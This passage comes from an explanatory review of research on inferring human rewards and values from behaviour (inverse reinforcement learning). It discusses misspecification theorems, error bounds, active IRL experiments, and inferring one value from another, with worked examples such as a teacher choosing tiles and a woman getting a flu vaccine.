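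These theorems are about what an observer can guarantee, not what usually happens. A sensible observer would reject the kitchen reward as absurd. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidate reward functions could remove some of the problem, provided the true one stays among them.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they prove a negative result for actions that vary continuously, such as how hard someone presses a pedal. For any set of observed actions, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the observer's model predicts but whose true reward function is very different from the inferred one. This person is unusually likely to take precisely the actions that the observer happened to see, a coincidence they say is unlikely in practice.

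Their positive result puts a limit on the average error:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the person and the model

The divergence is 0 if the model predicts the person's behaviour perfectly. The number c measures how sharply the evidence favours the best-fitting reward function. The limit holds only if c is above zero, which roughly means that when raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a simple exception on a grid of nine squares, where going up is best if the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. They also assume that only one reward function fits best.

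Under these conditions, a small error about the discount factor leads to a small error in the reward. This seems to contradict Skalse and Abate, but the kitchen example relies on many reward functions fitting equally well, which Hong and colleagues assume does not happen. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases.

The limit can also be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, a true discount factor of 0.8 and an assumed one of 0.9, the formula that Hong and colleagues derive allows a divergence of up to 20. For comparison, if someone always chooses the same action and the model gives each action a probability of one half, the divergence is only 0.69.

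Their experiments were more encouraging. They trained a program to imitate ten people playing Lunar Lander, and had an observer infer where the program was trying to land. The observer's error fell steadily as its human model moved from near-perfect play towards the way these people played. But the observer had only one number to infer, the position of the landing pad, so it could not have inferred anything like the kitchen reward. The experiment suggests that better human models help when the observer already knows roughly what kind of thing the person wants.

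### Reading a teacher or a delegator as a direct actor

None of these theorems mentions teaching or delegation, so applying them to either is an inference.

An observer who doesn't know that paying a cleaner leads to a clean floor is wrong about how actions change the world. Skalse and Abate's result implies that there is no useful guarantee about the inferred reward in this case, even if the rest of the observer's model of the human is right. The observer may also fail to count hiring a cleaner as a possible action. Skalse and Abate cite research by Freedman, Shah and Dragan in which mistakes about the available options were sometimes catastrophic.

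A teacher's most likely action is often not the best one for someone acting alone, so teaching is not one of the harmless cases either. In the earlier example of two equally good routes, the teacher crossed the safe orange tiles 90% of the time. An observer who assumed she was not teaching, with β = 1, would infer that she valued the orange route ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 units, more than the white one, when the true difference is zero.

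Hong and colleagues' limit still allows a large error here. If a model of direct action gives a slow cleaning lesson a probability of 1%, and the teacher always cleans that way, the divergence is ln(100), or about 4.6.

Inference can still succeed without a guarantee. In the tile experiments, where no colour could be enjoyable, standard IRL learned more from showing than from doing.

### Watching the same person in chosen environments

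A man who walks through a park to his office may like the park, or it may just be on his way. An observer could watch this commute for years without learning which. If his office moves across town and he still goes to the park, the observer has evidence that he likes it.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the observer chooses the environments. It first watches an expert in each available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward function. It then repeatedly picks the environment that should reveal most about what is still uncertain. After the first phase, the reward lost through wrong inferences shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, and this rate doesn't depend on the number of environments.

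One test used 100 random mazes, each with the same three goals of unknown value. A version of the method that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as an observer that took the mazes in turn did after 100. The full method took about 60 demonstrations to catch up with this version, so the first phase seems longer than necessary. When the observer could choose the maze, it often picked one in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that the squares without goals were all worth the same.

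In another test, with ten very different environments, the version without the first phase also produced rewards that worked better in new environments. Its worst loss across 1,000 new environments was about a third lower than when the observer took the ten in turn, and about half as large as when the observer used only one.

Active IRL could help with indirect action, for example by offering someone a cleaner who is certain to succeed. But the method assumes that the expert chooses well and that the observer knows how noisy the choices are. If the expert chooses less well than the observer assumes, the method's guarantee weakens in proportion. Nor can it distinguish a perfect minimiser of −R from a perfect maximiser of R, because both would behave the same way in every maze. The experts were also simulated, whereas real people in a specially arranged maze would probably realise that someone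 was trying to learn from them, and might change their behaviour to teach the observer.

### Inferring values from other values

People care about many things that they never get a chance to show, however well an observer chooses environments. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom. We can be confident that a stranger shares this preference without having seen them near a scorpion, because we assume that they value their health. The paper proposes that machines should infer one value from another in the same way.

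The main example is a woman called Miriam who gets a flu vaccine. Being vaccinated has no value to her in itself. It matters because of the difference it makes to her chance of getting flu:

value of an outcome = its value in itself + the difference it makes to other outcomes she values

Suppose a woman values getting flu at −100 and thinks the vaccine reduces her chance of getting it from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth 0.15 × 100 = 15 to her, so she will get the vaccine if she values the time and discomfort involved at −10. An observer who sees her get vaccinated, and who knows her beliefs and the −10, can infer that 0.15 times the badness of flu is more than 10, so she must value flu at below about −67.

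Standard IRL might instead conclude that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding. That explains the appointment, but not why she would switch to a pill that worked equally well, or keep away from a colleague with flu. A single number for how much she values something doesn't show why she values it. The same applies to the woman who hires a cleaner. An observer who thinks she likes paying cleaners won't know what to do if the cleaner is ill.

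This seems a good way to represent indirect action, and it could help an observer predict how people would react to events that have never happened. But the proposal includes no experiments. It also requires the observer to know what people believe about causes and effects and to assume that they pursue their basic values sensibly, so it needs normative assumptions as much as any other method does.

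de Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do when a value depends on a false belief. Suppose a man wants to smoke only because he thinks that smoking is harmless. An observer may correctly infer that he wants cigarettes, that he wants to be healthy, and that he is wrong about the connection. None of this settles whether an assistant should buy him the cigarettes.
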